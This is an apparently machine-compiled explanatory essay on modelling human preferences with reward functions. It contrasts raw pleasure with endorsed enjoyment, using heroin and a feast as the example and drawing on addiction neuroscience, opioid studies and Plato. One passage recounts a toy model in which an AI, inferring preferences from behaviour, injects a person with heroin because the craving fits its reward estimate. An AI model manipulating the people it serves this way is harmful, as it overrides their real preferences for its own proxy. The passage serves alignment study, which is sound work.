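# Generic Pleasure and Endorsed Enjoyment as Reward Functions for Modelling Human Preferences

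## Two reward functions for the same person

Generic pleasure and endorsed enjoyment are two reward functions for the same person. A reward function gives every outcome or experience a number, with a higher number meaning better by that function. Suppose someone could spend an evening at a feast or on heroin, and the heroin would feel better to them. Generic pleasure counts only how pleasant an experience is, so it ranks the heroin above the feast. Endorsed enjoyment counts pleasure only to the extent that people judge it to be genuine. It can rank the feast higher because most people, perhaps including this person, think well of the pleasure of a good meal and poorly of the pleasure of an opiate.

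"Generic pleasure" and "endorsed enjoyment" are descriptive labels, not established technical terms. Writers on pleasure, addiction and artificial intelligence have discussed the two rules under other names.

### Rewards, preferences and choices

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward function as a map from outcomes to real numbers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents can learn to act well by trial and error. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes the reward of a state as its intrinsic desirability. She contrasts this with the state's expected value, roughly the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that point on, given how it acts. Grinding coffee beans has a high expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee, even if only drinking the coffee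 is rewarding.

Someone who gives a dose of heroin a low score because they would lose their health and their job is judging its expected value, and a person who cared only about pleasure could agree. Generic pleasure and endorsed enjoyment differ in the reward they assign to the experience itself, apart from its aftermath. In practice, reward and expected value are easy to confuse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, whether people write the functions by hand or machines learn them. A low score for heroin on a questionnaire could therefore reflect an objection to the experience itself or to its consequences.

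The designer of an artificial learner decides what its rewards are, but nobody did this for human beings. Haas reports more than one theory of where human rewards come from. Evolved mechanisms may turn sensations into pleasant or unpleasant signals, and people may also set themselves goals, such as marriage or graduate school, and find reward in getting closer to them. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* treats it as uncertain whether pleasure and the brain's reward signals are the same thing. A modeller who writes down a reward function for a person is therefore choosing a description, and another modeller may choose a different one.

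A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as the feast above the heroin or the reverse, while a choice is the act of taking one option when another was available. Economists have often treated the two as the same for convenience. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) describes the standard concept of preference as a function that takes the state of the agent and the world and returns a decision, without describing the process in between. He contrasts this with a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand the rule, and so end up with two, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

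Every reward function ranks outcomes, but many reward functions produce the same ranking. If one function gives the heroin 9 and the feast 8, and another gives them 9 and 4 (the numbers are invented), both rank the heroin first. That ranking is enough to determine a single choice between certain outcomes, made without error. The size of the numbers matters when outcomes are risky. If an evening with neither scores 0, an even chance of heroin or nothing is worth 4.5, which is less than the feast under the first function and more than the feast under the second. Size also matters when experiences add up, since two feasts outscore one dose under the first function (16 to 9) but not under the second (8 to 9).

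It counts again when people choose erratically, as they do. The usual model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With scores of 9 and 8, the person takes the heroin about 73% of the time. With 9 and 4, they take it more than 99% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the gap between them, so the prediction stays the same. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the corresponding point that, in general, no single reward function fits preference data best unless the modeller fixes the score of some reference action in advance. This doesn't matter for predicting choices between pairs, but it does matter for sums. In the second example, two feasts total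 8 and lose to one dose at 9. Adding 10 to each score makes the two feasts win by 28 to 19. Totalling a person's pleasures therefore requires a zero point, which can't be worked out from paired choices.

### The two rules

The generic pleasure reward function, R_P, scores an experience by how pleasant it is, regardless of its source or what anyone thinks of it. The endorsed enjoyment reward function, R_E, counts that pleasantness only to the extent that people judge the pleasure genuine or worth having.

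"Pleasure" is used here in the broad sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), which covers all feeling good, including joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. A drug rush and a good dinner both qualify. Endorsement is a separate, favourable judgement about a pleasure, made by the person who feels it or by their community. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that fitting a score to many raters' pooled comparisons does not uncover a neutral human preference, because the score also reflects how the modeller combined them. R_E has the same problem if the community is the judge.

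To apply R_P, one needs to know only how an experience feels, while R_E usually also requires knowing what caused it. If heroin and a banquet produced exactly the same feeling, R_P would have to give them the same number, but R_E could give them different ones. R_E therefore doesn't fit easily with the simple definition of a reward function in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where the reward depends on the outcome and not on how it came about. One can keep the definition by including the history in the outcome, so that "pleasure from heroin" and "pleasure from food" are separate outcomes. People do seem to care about such histories. *Preferences over non-rewards*, an essay on human values that resist this kind of modelling, gives the example of people who resent a situation because someone manipulated them into it, and who would have minded it much less had they got there on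 their own.

The closest precedent for giving one person several reward functions is *Acknowledging human preference types to support value*, a proposal for teaching machines what people value. It gives separate reward functions to liking (the pleasure felt), wanting (the urge that prompts action) and approving (the judgement that something fits one's goals or self-image). The modeller would estimate liking from facial expressions, wanting from behaviour, and approving by asking people to rate each state numerically. R_P is close to the liking function. R_E requires both liking and approval, so it differs from the approving function. For example, the proposal lists working as something people approve of without liking it or wanting to do it. R_E would give such work no reward, because there is no pleasure in it to endorse.

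*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a related measure, "reflective endorsement", which is the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they look back on it with the preferences they have by then. It applies to a whole stretch of life rather than a single pleasure, and the result can depend on when the person looks back. For example, someone might endorse an evening on heroin that same night but no longer endorse it a year later.

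### Three jobs for a reward function

A modeller may want a reward function to predict what someone does, to represent what they prefer, or to represent what is good for them. The last is their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Welfare and preference differ even when drugs are not involved. A man may prefer that an old friend recover from an illness even if he will never hear about it, and it is hard to see how the recovery makes his own life go better.

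Some writers build these distinctions into their notation. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) uses one symbol for reward and another for the utility that bears on welfare. It classes the first as a hidden variable in a model of learning and the second as a welfare criterion. In *Acknowledging human preference types to support value*, the wanting function alone gives a descriptive model of how people act, and the approving function alone gives a normative one.

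A dependent user goes out every morning to buy heroin, wishes they did not, and would gladly trade the habit for a life of ordinary dinners. A reward function that scores heroin very high predicts this behaviour well but misstates the preference, since the user would rank the life of dinners first. One that scores heroin low gets the ranking right but wrongly predicts that the user will stay at home. A modeller can correct that prediction by adding a planner, the part of the model that turns rewards into choices and that may include cravings, mistakes and weakness of will, but then much of the prediction comes from the planner. R_P can also predict behaviour badly, because some users go on seeking a drug after the pleasure has faded, when a function that counts only pleasure would predict that they lose interest.

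Neither the mornings nor the wish settles what is good for the user. According to hedonism about welfare, only pleasure and pain in themselves make a life go better or worse for the person living it, so the pleasure of the dose counts in full, and so does all the misery that follows. Someone who thinks a pleasure must be worth having before it improves a life will score the dose itself lower, even if they agree with the hedonist on every fact about what the user does and says.

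*Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* uses a small model to show what happens when one function has to do two of these jobs. A machine can either inject a person with heroin or leave them alone. People it injects then desperately seek heroin, while people it leaves alone mildly avoid it. At first the machine is more than 90% confident that the person prefers to avoid heroin, so it does nothing. Then it learns how people behave in both situations. It assumes that they act rationally on their preferences, so only one candidate function fits, in which the person strongly prefers heroin if injected and mildly prefers to avoid it if not. Under that function an injection scores 2 and leaving the person alone scores 1, so the machine injects the person.

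The function predicts the behaviour perfectly but gives a terrible account of what the person wanted. The error comes from the assumed link between preference and behaviour, since the injection overrides the person's earlier preference and the machine treats the craving as evidence of a preference. Further observation will not correct this, because a sufficiently complicated preference can make any behaviour look rational. A reader's comment on the model raises another problem. Desperate seeking might show that having heroin is very good for the addict or that going without is very bad, and the difference between the two rewards is the same in both cases. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dependence on assumptions when the data are stated preferences. Nobody can observe a person's reward function,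 so inferring it requires an assumption about how people form the preferences they express.

The word "genuine" can also shift from describing an experience to defining what a machine should pursue. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a bundle of features that normally go together, such as feeling good, smiling and saying that one is happy, and considers what to do when they separate. One of its cases is a person who cannot form new memories. Saying that this person lacks "true happiness" may be a harmless refinement of a description. But if a machine is pursuing happiness, the same remark means that it may sacrifice this person's happiness to other goals. Calling the pleasure of heroin false can likewise refine a description or change the machine's target, and a survey that supports the description does not by itself support the change of target.

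### Four things a model could track

Behind these difficulties is a plain fact about people, which is that several different things in them could ground a score. Subjective welfare, the part of welfare that depends on a person's own states and point of view, has at least four candidates:

- hedonic states, which are conscious feelings of pleasure and displeasure, such as the rush after an injection;
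- felt desires, which draw attention and prompt pursuit or avoidance, such as the craving that the sight of a needle sets off;
- judgements of value, such as the belief that one would be better off clean;
- choices, such as buying the drug.

R_P uses only hedonic states, while R_E also uses judgements of value. Neither uses felt desires or choices, although these are often the easiest to detect from outside. Desires and choices are not safe substitutes for hedonic states or judgements of value, because the four do not always change together. Sotala cites work showing that an intervention can suppress wanting without affecting liking, and vice versa. An addict may crave a drug that they no longer enjoy and believe they should give up. Other divisions are possible. *Wanting and liking*, for example, distinguishes basic from more thoughtful forms of both wanting and liking.

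Choices are the least plausible candidate for being part of welfare in their own right. A person with almost total paralysis makes few visible choices but can care about their life as much as anyone does. One can also imagine a being that forms plans and carries them out although nothing appeals to it and it believes nothing is worthwhile. It is difficult to say what such a being would lose if its plans failed. Relying on judgements of value is also a problem, because infants and many animals presumably feel pleasure without judging whether it is worth having. If R_E requires the subject's own endorsement, their pleasures score zero. If it uses other people's judgement, the score depends on attitudes that the infant or animal does not have.

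*Acknowledging human preference types to support value* tries several ways of combining the candidates into one number. In its example, Bob, a dieter with a sweet tooth, may eat sugar, see it and resist, or never see it at all. One rule penalises the squared distance of his liking, wanting and approving scores from 100, which makes eating the sugar the best outcome. Another takes the lowest of the three scores when things are bad, the approving score when they are middling, and the average when they are good, which makes never seeing the sugar the best outcome. Both rules require the modeller to put the three scores on a common scale, but there is no obvious unit for comparing pleasure with approval.

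## Pleasure as such, and whether heroin gives the most of it

Comparing an evening on heroin with an evening of feasting assumes that both contain some amount of pleasantness and that the heroin evening contains more. Philosophers have long disagreed about what pleasantness is. Whether heroin gives more of it is a factual question, and the answer appears to be no for many people, especially those who have never taken an opioid.

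### What pleasant experiences have in common

On the simplest view, pleasure is a single felt quality that comes in degrees. A hot bath, a joke and a dose of heroin all produce the same quality, though in different ways. John Locke held something close to this view in the seventeenth century, describing pleasure and pain as simple ideas that people know only by feeling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can enjoy a taste less on one occasion than on another, depending for instance on how well fed they are, while its flavour and strength stay much the same. The pleasantness must therefore be something in addition to ordinary sensations like sweetness.

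People who look for this common quality often fail to find it. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, couldn't find it in his own experience. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, lists the pleasures of drinking when very thirsty, listening to music, solving a problem, watching a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and denies that they share any distinctive quality. The warmth of an opiate and the pleasure of an evening of food and conversation seem to differ at least as much.

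Defenders of the felt quality reply that introspection is a poor way to look for it. Demanding mental tasks seem to reduce brain activity that may represent how a person currently feels, so studying a pleasure closely could make it harder to notice. Sidgwick's failure to find the quality would then be weak evidence against it. There may also be a few pleasant feelings instead of one, in which case R_P would need some way to weigh them against each other.

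The main alternative is that all pleasures involve a certain attitude in the person who has them. Sidgwick proposed that a pleasure is a feeling that the person finds desirable while feeling it. For Parfit, pleasures are experiences that people want while having them, and the more they want them, the greater the pleasure. The philosopher Fred Feldman goes further and treats pleasure as an attitude like belief, which can be directed at almost anything and need not involve any feeling. His view doesn't easily explain a pleasant nap or a vague good mood, since neither is obviously about anything. It also seems to imply that infants and animals need fairly sophisticated thoughts to enjoy themselves.

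In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book on how people explain their actions, Carruthers objects to defining pleasure in terms of desire. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean to desire something one knows one already has. The desire can't be for the experience to continue either, because someone who takes pleasure in finishing a tedious job rarely wants to go on with it or start another. He instead explains desire in terms of pleasure, so that to desire an outcome is to represent it as pleasant. He thinks pleasure carries information about adaptive value, roughly what is good for the organism, and that this information can be wrong. Presumably, a drug that acts directly on the brain could easily make it wrong, but R_P would still count the resulting pleasure in full.

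If pleasure is a felt quality, comparing heroin with a meal is like comparing the loudness of a drum and a violin. They sound very different, but one can be louder even if nobody has compared them. If pleasure is an attitude, the comparison depends on how much the person likes each experience while having it. Two people could then have the same drowsy, floating sensation but get very different amounts of pleasure from it because one of them hates feeling out of control. A modeller who accepts the felt-quality view has a reason to look for a physical measure of pleasure, while one who accepts the attitude view has more reason to rely on what people report at the time.

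The attitude has to be narrow, or R_P no longer measures pleasure. Parfit describes Freud near the end of his life refusing painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. The euphoria would have been more pleasant, and Parfit advises against stretching "pleasant" to cover what Freud preferred. If R_P counted every preference between experiences, it would score thinking in torment above the euphoria and measure part of what R_E is meant to measure.

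R_P also has to leave out cravings. Parfit imagines a drug that causes an extremely strong desire for another injection every morning, although neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A user with a guaranteed supply satisfies a powerful desire every day but gets no pleasure from it, so R_P would give these injections a score of zero. If pleasure is an attitude, it must therefore be something like liking the experience one is having, rather than wanting one that hasn't happened yet.

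### Intensity and duration

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, gave the best-known list of ways to measure a pleasure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Two of his measures, intensity and duration, describe the pleasure itself. The others concern how certain it is, how soon it will come, whether pleasure or pain is likely to follow, and how many people it affects. Pain is likely to follow heroin use, which lowers the expected value of taking the drug but doesn't make the dose itself less pleasant.

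Intensity and duration combine naturally into a total. If p(t) is how pleasant an experience is at moment t, with negative values for unpleasant moments, then

R_P(experience) = ∫ p(t) dt

taken over the length of the experience. Suppose a heroin rush scores 10 for two minutes and the calm that follows scores 3 for three hours, while a feast scores 5 for two hours (the numbers are invented). Counting in minutes, the heroin totals 20 + 540 = 560 and the feast totals 600. The feast wins, although no moment of it comes close to the rush. If the calm scores 4 instead of 3, the heroin wins by 740 to 600.

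"Heroin feels better" can therefore be a claim about the best moment or about the whole evening, and stories about the rush support only the first. One of the few sets of ratings taken after injected heroin suggests that the later period matters. In *Understanding Heroin Overdose*, the median rating of feeling "high" rose from 0 before the injection to 1.5 after three minutes and 2.0 after eight, and was still 2.0 after half an hour. But feeling high isn't the same as feeling good. Adding up pleasure over the evening also assumes that a score of 10 means twice as much pleasure as a score of 5, and people may not use a rating scale this way.

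### Wanting and liking

Much of heroin's reputation for pleasure comes from what people will do to get it. Their behaviour is good evidence of pleasure only if people work hardest for what they enjoy most. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the early 1990s that this does not hold in addiction, because the brain produces wanting and liking through different mechanisms.

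Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they came to this view. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by observing rats' facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should stop licking their lips at sweet tastes.

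Some of the rats had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions involved in reward, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. This was more than a fixed reflex, because after taste-aversion training the rats gaped at a sweet taste they had previously liked, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their liking reactions to another sweet taste.

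Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on wanting. According to *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and are harder to distract from it, but they show no stronger liking reactions when they get it. Wanting can therefore disappear or grow without a matching change in liking.

Experiments with salt show that neither wanting nor liking depends only on the thing consumed. Rats normally gape at a solution saltier than seawater, but they lick their lips at it when their bodies are short of salt. People short of salt also report enjoying it. In one experiment, researchers gave intense doses of salt to rats that were short of it for the first time in their lives. These rats had never had a chance to enjoy salt at that strength, so a memory of past pleasure can't explain why they showed the brain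 activity associated with wanting it. This result separates wanting from liking less decisively than the dopamine experiments do, because a rat that is short of salt also likes it on tasting it.

A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels, and Robinson and Berridge put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction rather than conscious pleasure. But the human evidence agrees with the rat evidence. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, yet patients who are apathetic about rewards still give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes. In other studies, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them.

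Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction builds on these findings. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a needle or a familiar street corner. This sensitisation can last for months or years after the last dose. Since dopamine drives wanting but not liking, the urge to take the drug grows even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. In one experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine so small that they said it had no effect and must be a placebo, although they would not work for an actual placebo. A model that inferred pleasure from effort would assign pleasure to that dose, though none of them reported any.

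Most of the early evidence for the theory came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, and some researchers doubt that it covers heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026) respond to these doubts in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* In one study they discuss, people addicted to heroin received 50 mg of it intravenously. The dose produced a euphoric high, but brain scans showed no measurable release of dopamine. This supports the view that dopamine isn't what makes heroin pleasant, but also raises the question of whether dopamine explains the craving. Robinson and Berridge point out that the participants were long-term users on methadone, whose dopamine response may have been temporarily suppressed. The scans are also insensitive, since dopamine may have to rise fivefold to change the measurement by 10%.

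They conclude that the theory does apply to opioids, mainly because repeated doses of morphine sensitise the dopamine system in rodents. They know of no experiment that has tested this in humans with any opioid, or of any comparable animal studies of dopamine release with heroin. In one human experiment, drug cues activated the nucleus accumbens of heroin users more than cues for tasty food did, while the food cues had the stronger effect in people who didn't use heroin. But the experiment measured how the brain responds to the prospect of heroin or food, which is closer to wanting than to liking.

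An addict can therefore crave heroin while enjoying it less than before, without being mistaken about their own pleasure. R_P should score the dose by how much the addict enjoys it, however strong the craving. Heroin may still give a lot of pleasure, since opioids can act on liking as well as wanting.

### A brain signature of pleasure

If pleasure is one quality that comes in degrees, a brain scan might be able to measure it without relying on effort or on anyone's report. Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023) tried to develop such a measure in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*. They combined brain scans of 494 people from 28 earlier studies. Ten of the studies, with 224 participants, used pleasant music, pictures of appetising food, erotic images, pleasant social scenes or the prospect of money. The other 18 involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental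 tasks. They used a statistical model to look for a pattern of activity that the pleasures shared and the other experiences lacked.

Kragel and colleagues tested the resulting pattern, or signature, on people whose scans were not used to build it. Given a scan of someone tasting a pleasant drink and another of someone tasting a neutral one, the signature scored the pleasant drink higher about 80% of the time. With cartoon captions, it distinguished a humorous task from a matching task without jokes 82% of the time. It did worse with money, distinguishing large from small rewards on offer, and wins from losses, 68% of the time in each case. We would hope for this in a measure of pleasure, because small sums of money can motivate people without delighting them. However, the test with drinks had only 13 participants, and the plausible range for its accuracy was 62% to 97%.

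The signature also has some connection with the brain's own opioids. Heroin acts mainly on the mu-opioid receptor. In rodents, drugs that activate this receptor increase liking reactions when injected into small "hotspots" but suppress them when injected into neighbouring areas. Kragel and colleagues applied the signature to scans from an existing experiment in which 19 people received naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, in one session and a placebo in another. Naloxone reduced their reported pleasure from erotic images by about half a standard deviation and the signature's response by a similar amount, but had no clear effect on either measure for money. The signature also tended to be stronger in brain areas where the gene for the mu-opioid receptor is more active, although this correlation was small and no clearer than the one for a dopamine receptor gene.

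A shared pattern of brain activity, or signature, gives some support to the idea that pleasures have something in common. That common element could be a feeling, but it could just as well be an attitude of liking. Kragel and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean pleasure is all of one kind, and the signature was much less accurate at detecting humour when they restricted it to four regions linked to pleasure in rodents. None of the studies included a drug high, so nobody knows how heroin would score, or whether the score would still track pleasure in someone on opioids.

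### How opioids feel to people who take them

The most direct way to find out how pleasant an opioid feels is to give people one and ask them. Eikemo, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Opioid analgesic effects on subjective well-being in the operating theatre*, did this with 269 patients at a Norwegian hospital who were about to have minor surgery. The patients rated from 0 to 10 how good and how anxious they felt, immediately before receiving an intravenous opioid and again one minute after. The first 159 received remifentanil and the other 110 oxycodone.

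Only 23% of the patients felt better after remifentanil and 34% after oxycodone, although Eikemo and colleagues had expected the drugs to make them feel better. Average ratings of feeling good fell from 6.9 to 6.4 with remifentanil and barely changed with oxycodone (7.7 before and 7.5 after). The drugs were clearly having an effect, since average ratings of feeling intoxicated were above 6 out of 10. Patients rated remifentanil's effects 4.8 for liking and 4.9 for unpleasantness, and oxycodone's 5.4 for liking and 3.8 for unpleasantness.

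Patients with more past experience of opioids were more likely to feel better after the injection. Among those who had never taken one, 18% (14 of 80) felt better. The proportion was about 30% among those with some experience and 57% (8 of 14) among those who had once taken opioids for more than two weeks. The last group is tiny, and Eikemo and colleagues present this part of their analysis as exploratory.

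Minutes before surgery is a poor time to test whether opioids cause euphoria. The study also had no placebo group to show how patients would have felt without the drug, and oxycodone takes two to eight minutes to reach its full effect. *Affective effects of pre-surgery opioids (AFFECT2)*, a follow-up trial, was designed to compare three opioids, at three doses each, with a placebo. But laboratory studies without surgery have produced similar results. Eikemo and colleagues cite a 1955 study in which healthy men who didn't use drugs tended to feel worse after injections of morphine or heroin. In *The μ-opioid receptor agonist remifentanil induces acute dysphoria irrespective of its analgesic properties*, 21 healthy men received saline and two doses of remifentanil, and the drug lowered their mood.

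In other experiments, opioids increased pleasure that came from something else. The University of Helsinki's *Short-term use of opioids intensifies feelings of pleasure and dilutes negative emotional responses* describes a study in which 31 healthy young men reported more pleasure from film clips while receiving remifentanil. Eikemo, Løseth and colleagues gave volunteers five sugar solutions. Morphine made the sweetest one more pleasant, and naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, made it less so. Neither drug had this effect on the weaker solutions. An opioid can evidently enhance a pleasure without being very pleasant on its own. These results also complicate the choice between heroin and a feast, because part of the pleasure of a feast seems to come from the brain's own opioids.

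People who already take drugs give more favourable ratings. In *The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017) has no meaningful abuse potential in recreational drug users*, 47 recreational users rated their overall liking of several drugs on a 100-point scale with a neutral midpoint. A 40 mg dose of oxycodone averaged 73.9, and placebo averaged 52.6. Even in this group, the average for oxycodone was only about halfway from neutral to the top. The standard deviation was 24 points, so some users must have liked the drug a great deal and others hardly at all.

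Some of this variation comes from consistent differences between people. Hass, Roland and colleagues, in *Reliability of subjective effects of an opioid in healthy volunteers*, found that people's responses to oxycodone were fairly consistent across tests and had no significant correlation with blood levels of the drug. Personal history may matter too. Robinson and Berridge's 2026 review mentions a study in which adults who had experienced childhood trauma both liked and wanted morphine more than other adults did.

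### Tolerance and adaptation

A drug that is pleasant at first may not stay pleasant. Opponent-process theory, which formalises the older view that people stay addicted to avoid withdrawal, offers an explanation. According to the theory, a drug sets off a pleasant process, and the body responds with an unpleasant one that pulls the person back towards normal. With repeated use the pleasant process stays the same, but the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer, so the user gets less pleasure from each dose and feels worse when it wears off.

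Suppose the pleasant process is worth 8 and the opposing one is worth 1 at first and 6 later (again, invented numbers). An early dose then gives a net pleasure of 7, and a later one gives only 2. A new user who skips a dose feels normal, at 0, but an established user who skips one feels bad, at −6. Taking the drug therefore improves how the new user feels by 7 and how the established user feels by 8. The later dose is much less pleasant, but the user has slightly more reason to take it. On this account, even someone who pursued only pleasure and the avoidance of pain might seek heroin harder as it became less enjoyable. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, but they deny that this explains addiction in general, since people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

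Users don't remember the pleasure simply declining. In *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk by Affecting Transition to Addiction*, people with opioid addiction recalled how the drug had felt at different stages. Of the 394 who described their first use, 65% said it had not been comfortable. Of those asked about their use after becoming dependent, only 13% said the same, and 53% reported frequent, intense pleasure. The answers rely on memory, sometimes of events years earlier, and some of the pleasure dependent users reported may be relief from withdrawal. Comparing first use with dependence could also miss a peak in between. Even so, the answers agree with Eikemo and colleagues' finding that people with more experience of opioids were more likely to feel better after taking one.

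Eating the same food repeatedly also makes it less pleasant. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), a paper on how people and machines might choose their own goals, reviews this and other evidence of hedonic adaptation, the tendency for good things to give less pleasure as people get used to them. In a well-known study, lottery winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent results had been better or worse than they expected. It would therefore be unfair to compare someone's first heroin rush with a meal they have already eaten several times that week.

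R_P scores a particular dose of heroin for a particular person in their present condition, and it scores a meal the same way. The evidence suggests that most people who have never taken an opioid would find a first dose neutral or unpleasant, and they would probably enjoy an ordinary good dinner more. Many people who already use opioids or other drugs do find opioids pleasant, some intensely so. But it is unknown whether even they enjoy heroin more than a feast, because none of these studies had the same people rate both on one scale. It is quite possible that some people get the most pleasure from heroin, but a modeller would need a person's own ratings to know this, and could not infer it from the drug's reputation or from how hard the person tries to get it.

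## What it means to endorse a pleasure as genuine

R_E counts a pleasure only to the extent that people judge it genuine, and people can mean different things by "genuine". Someone who says that the pleasure of heroin isn't genuine might mean that the user isn't really feeling pleasure, that the pleasure rests on a mistake, that it isn't worth having, or that it doesn't express who the user is. Some of these complaints would also lower the score under R_P, and some hardly apply to heroin. The judgment also depends on who makes it, which could be the user now, the same user when better informed, people who have tried both heroin and good dinners, or the whole community.

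### Pleasures that aren't there

In the *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), Plato made the first sustained attempt to argue that pleasures can be false. Socrates argues for this against Protarchus, who defends pleasure. As *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* explains, the dialogue as a whole is about whether the human good is pleasure or reason. Socrates answers that the best life contains both, but that reason does more to make it good.

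Socrates and Protarchus agree that pain comes when the body's natural state breaks down and pleasure comes when the body returns to it, so hunger is painful and eating is pleasant. When neither change is happening, or the changes are too small to notice, a person feels neither pleasure nor pain. Socrates thinks people who call this neutral state pleasant because nothing hurts are wrong, just as they would be if they called something gold when it was neither gold nor silver. According to *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (Crisp and Kringelbach, 2017), he goes further in the *Republic* and claims that most bodily pleasure is only the absence of pain, which looks pleasant by contrast. He also calculates there that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's.

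This complaint fits some heroin use. If a dose only ends a dependent user's withdrawal, the hours of feeling normal that follow aren't pleasant, even if the user is grateful for them. (Plato would still count the return to normal as a pleasure while it was happening, because it restores the body.) The complaint doesn't fit a user who feels euphoric. It also can't explain why R_P and R_E disagree, because both score the hours of feeling normal as zero.

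### False beliefs and false sizes

The most famous false pleasures in the *Philebus* are ones that people really feel. Plato imagines a scribe in the soul who writes down a person's opinions and a painter who illustrates them. A man who expects to come into a lot of gold sees a picture of himself enjoying it, and the picture delights him. As Wolfsdorf (2020) reads the passage, what the man believes is false, so his state of believing it is false, and the picture is false too because the painter bases it on the belief.

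Protarchus objects that the opinion is false in such a case, but nobody would call the pleasure itself false. Socrates replies that someone with a false opinion still really holds an opinion, just as someone who delights in gold that will never arrive still really feels pleasure. If an opinion can be real and yet false about the world, he sees no reason why a pleasure can't be. Even if he is right, he has conceded that the man's pleasure feels just as good as it would if the gold were coming. R_P would count this pleasure in full, while R_E could count it for less if the judge cares about truth.

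Looking forward to a dose of heroin is a better example of this sort of falsehood than the rush itself. Craving can grow while enjoyment fades, so an established user may happily picture a high that never comes, much as the man pictures his gold. But users generally know what they have injected, and the rush doesn't depend on their believing anything else. If pleasure carries information, as Carruthers thinks, the rush could still mislead, but so could the pleasure of an artificial sweetener, and it seems odd to call that pleasure fake.

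Socrates also argues that people misjudge the size of their pleasures. A pleasure looks bigger next to a pain, just as distance distorts how big an object looks. In *A Story of Corruption*, Proios treats this as a kind of perceptual illusion and finds an objection to hedonism in it. He argues that Socrates thinks hedonists judge the value of pleasure by how large it appears, and that the so-called greatest pleasures are the clearest cases of the illusion.

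This fits dependent users rather well. If opponent-process theory is right, a dose that relieves an established user's withdrawal can bring a bigger improvement than their first dose did while being much less pleasant, and the user could easily mistake it for the greater pleasure. Plato would discount the part of the pleasure that is only apparent, and someone applying R_P should do the same. So this complaint, too, is a reason to correct the measurement of pleasure but not a reason to prefer R_E.

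### Worth having and being one's own

Socrates suggests that a pleasure can be bad only by being false. Protarchus answers that this is the reverse of the truth, since people call pleasures bad because of some other great evil that comes with them. Many people think badly of heroin for this reason, but overdoses, debt and lost jobs count against the drug's expected value, not against the pleasure itself.

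Asking people about a dose with no after-effects can separate the two objections. Someone who no longer minds the dose was objecting to its consequences, while someone who still thinks the pleasure isn't worth having is objecting to the pleasure itself. R_E differs most clearly from R_P in the second case.

It is less obvious what could make a harmless pleasure not worth having. One possible answer comes from Plato's discussion of intense pleasures. A person with a fever is thirstier than a healthy person and so gets more pleasure from a drink, and scratching feels wonderful only to someone with an itch. Socrates concludes that the greatest pleasures arise from something wrong with the body or soul. A dose that feels good because the user is in withdrawal is a lot like scratching an itch, but a first dose taken by someone in no discomfort isn't. Another possible objection is that the user's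 pleasure responds only to its own chemical cause, while the diner's responds to good things, the food and the company. This objection would apply to every dose, including the first.

Finally, people may call a pleasure fake because it doesn't express who the person is. They might say this of a heroin user who hates the habit and feels that the drug has taken over, but it would be strange to say it of someone who has happily arranged their life around the drug. But the philosopher Scanlon notes that a desire could belong to a person because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. If the same is true of pleasures, the pleasure of heroin could be a person's own after twenty years of use, even if they wish it weren't.

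When the usual signs of happiness no longer occur together, *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends asking why people value happiness. If someone smiles without feeling happy, for example, or feels happy without smiling, a machine should go by the feeling, because people value happiness as an inner state. This approach handles forced smiles and frozen face muscles, but not heroin, where the inner state is present and only the favourable judgement is missing.

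### The person's own verdict

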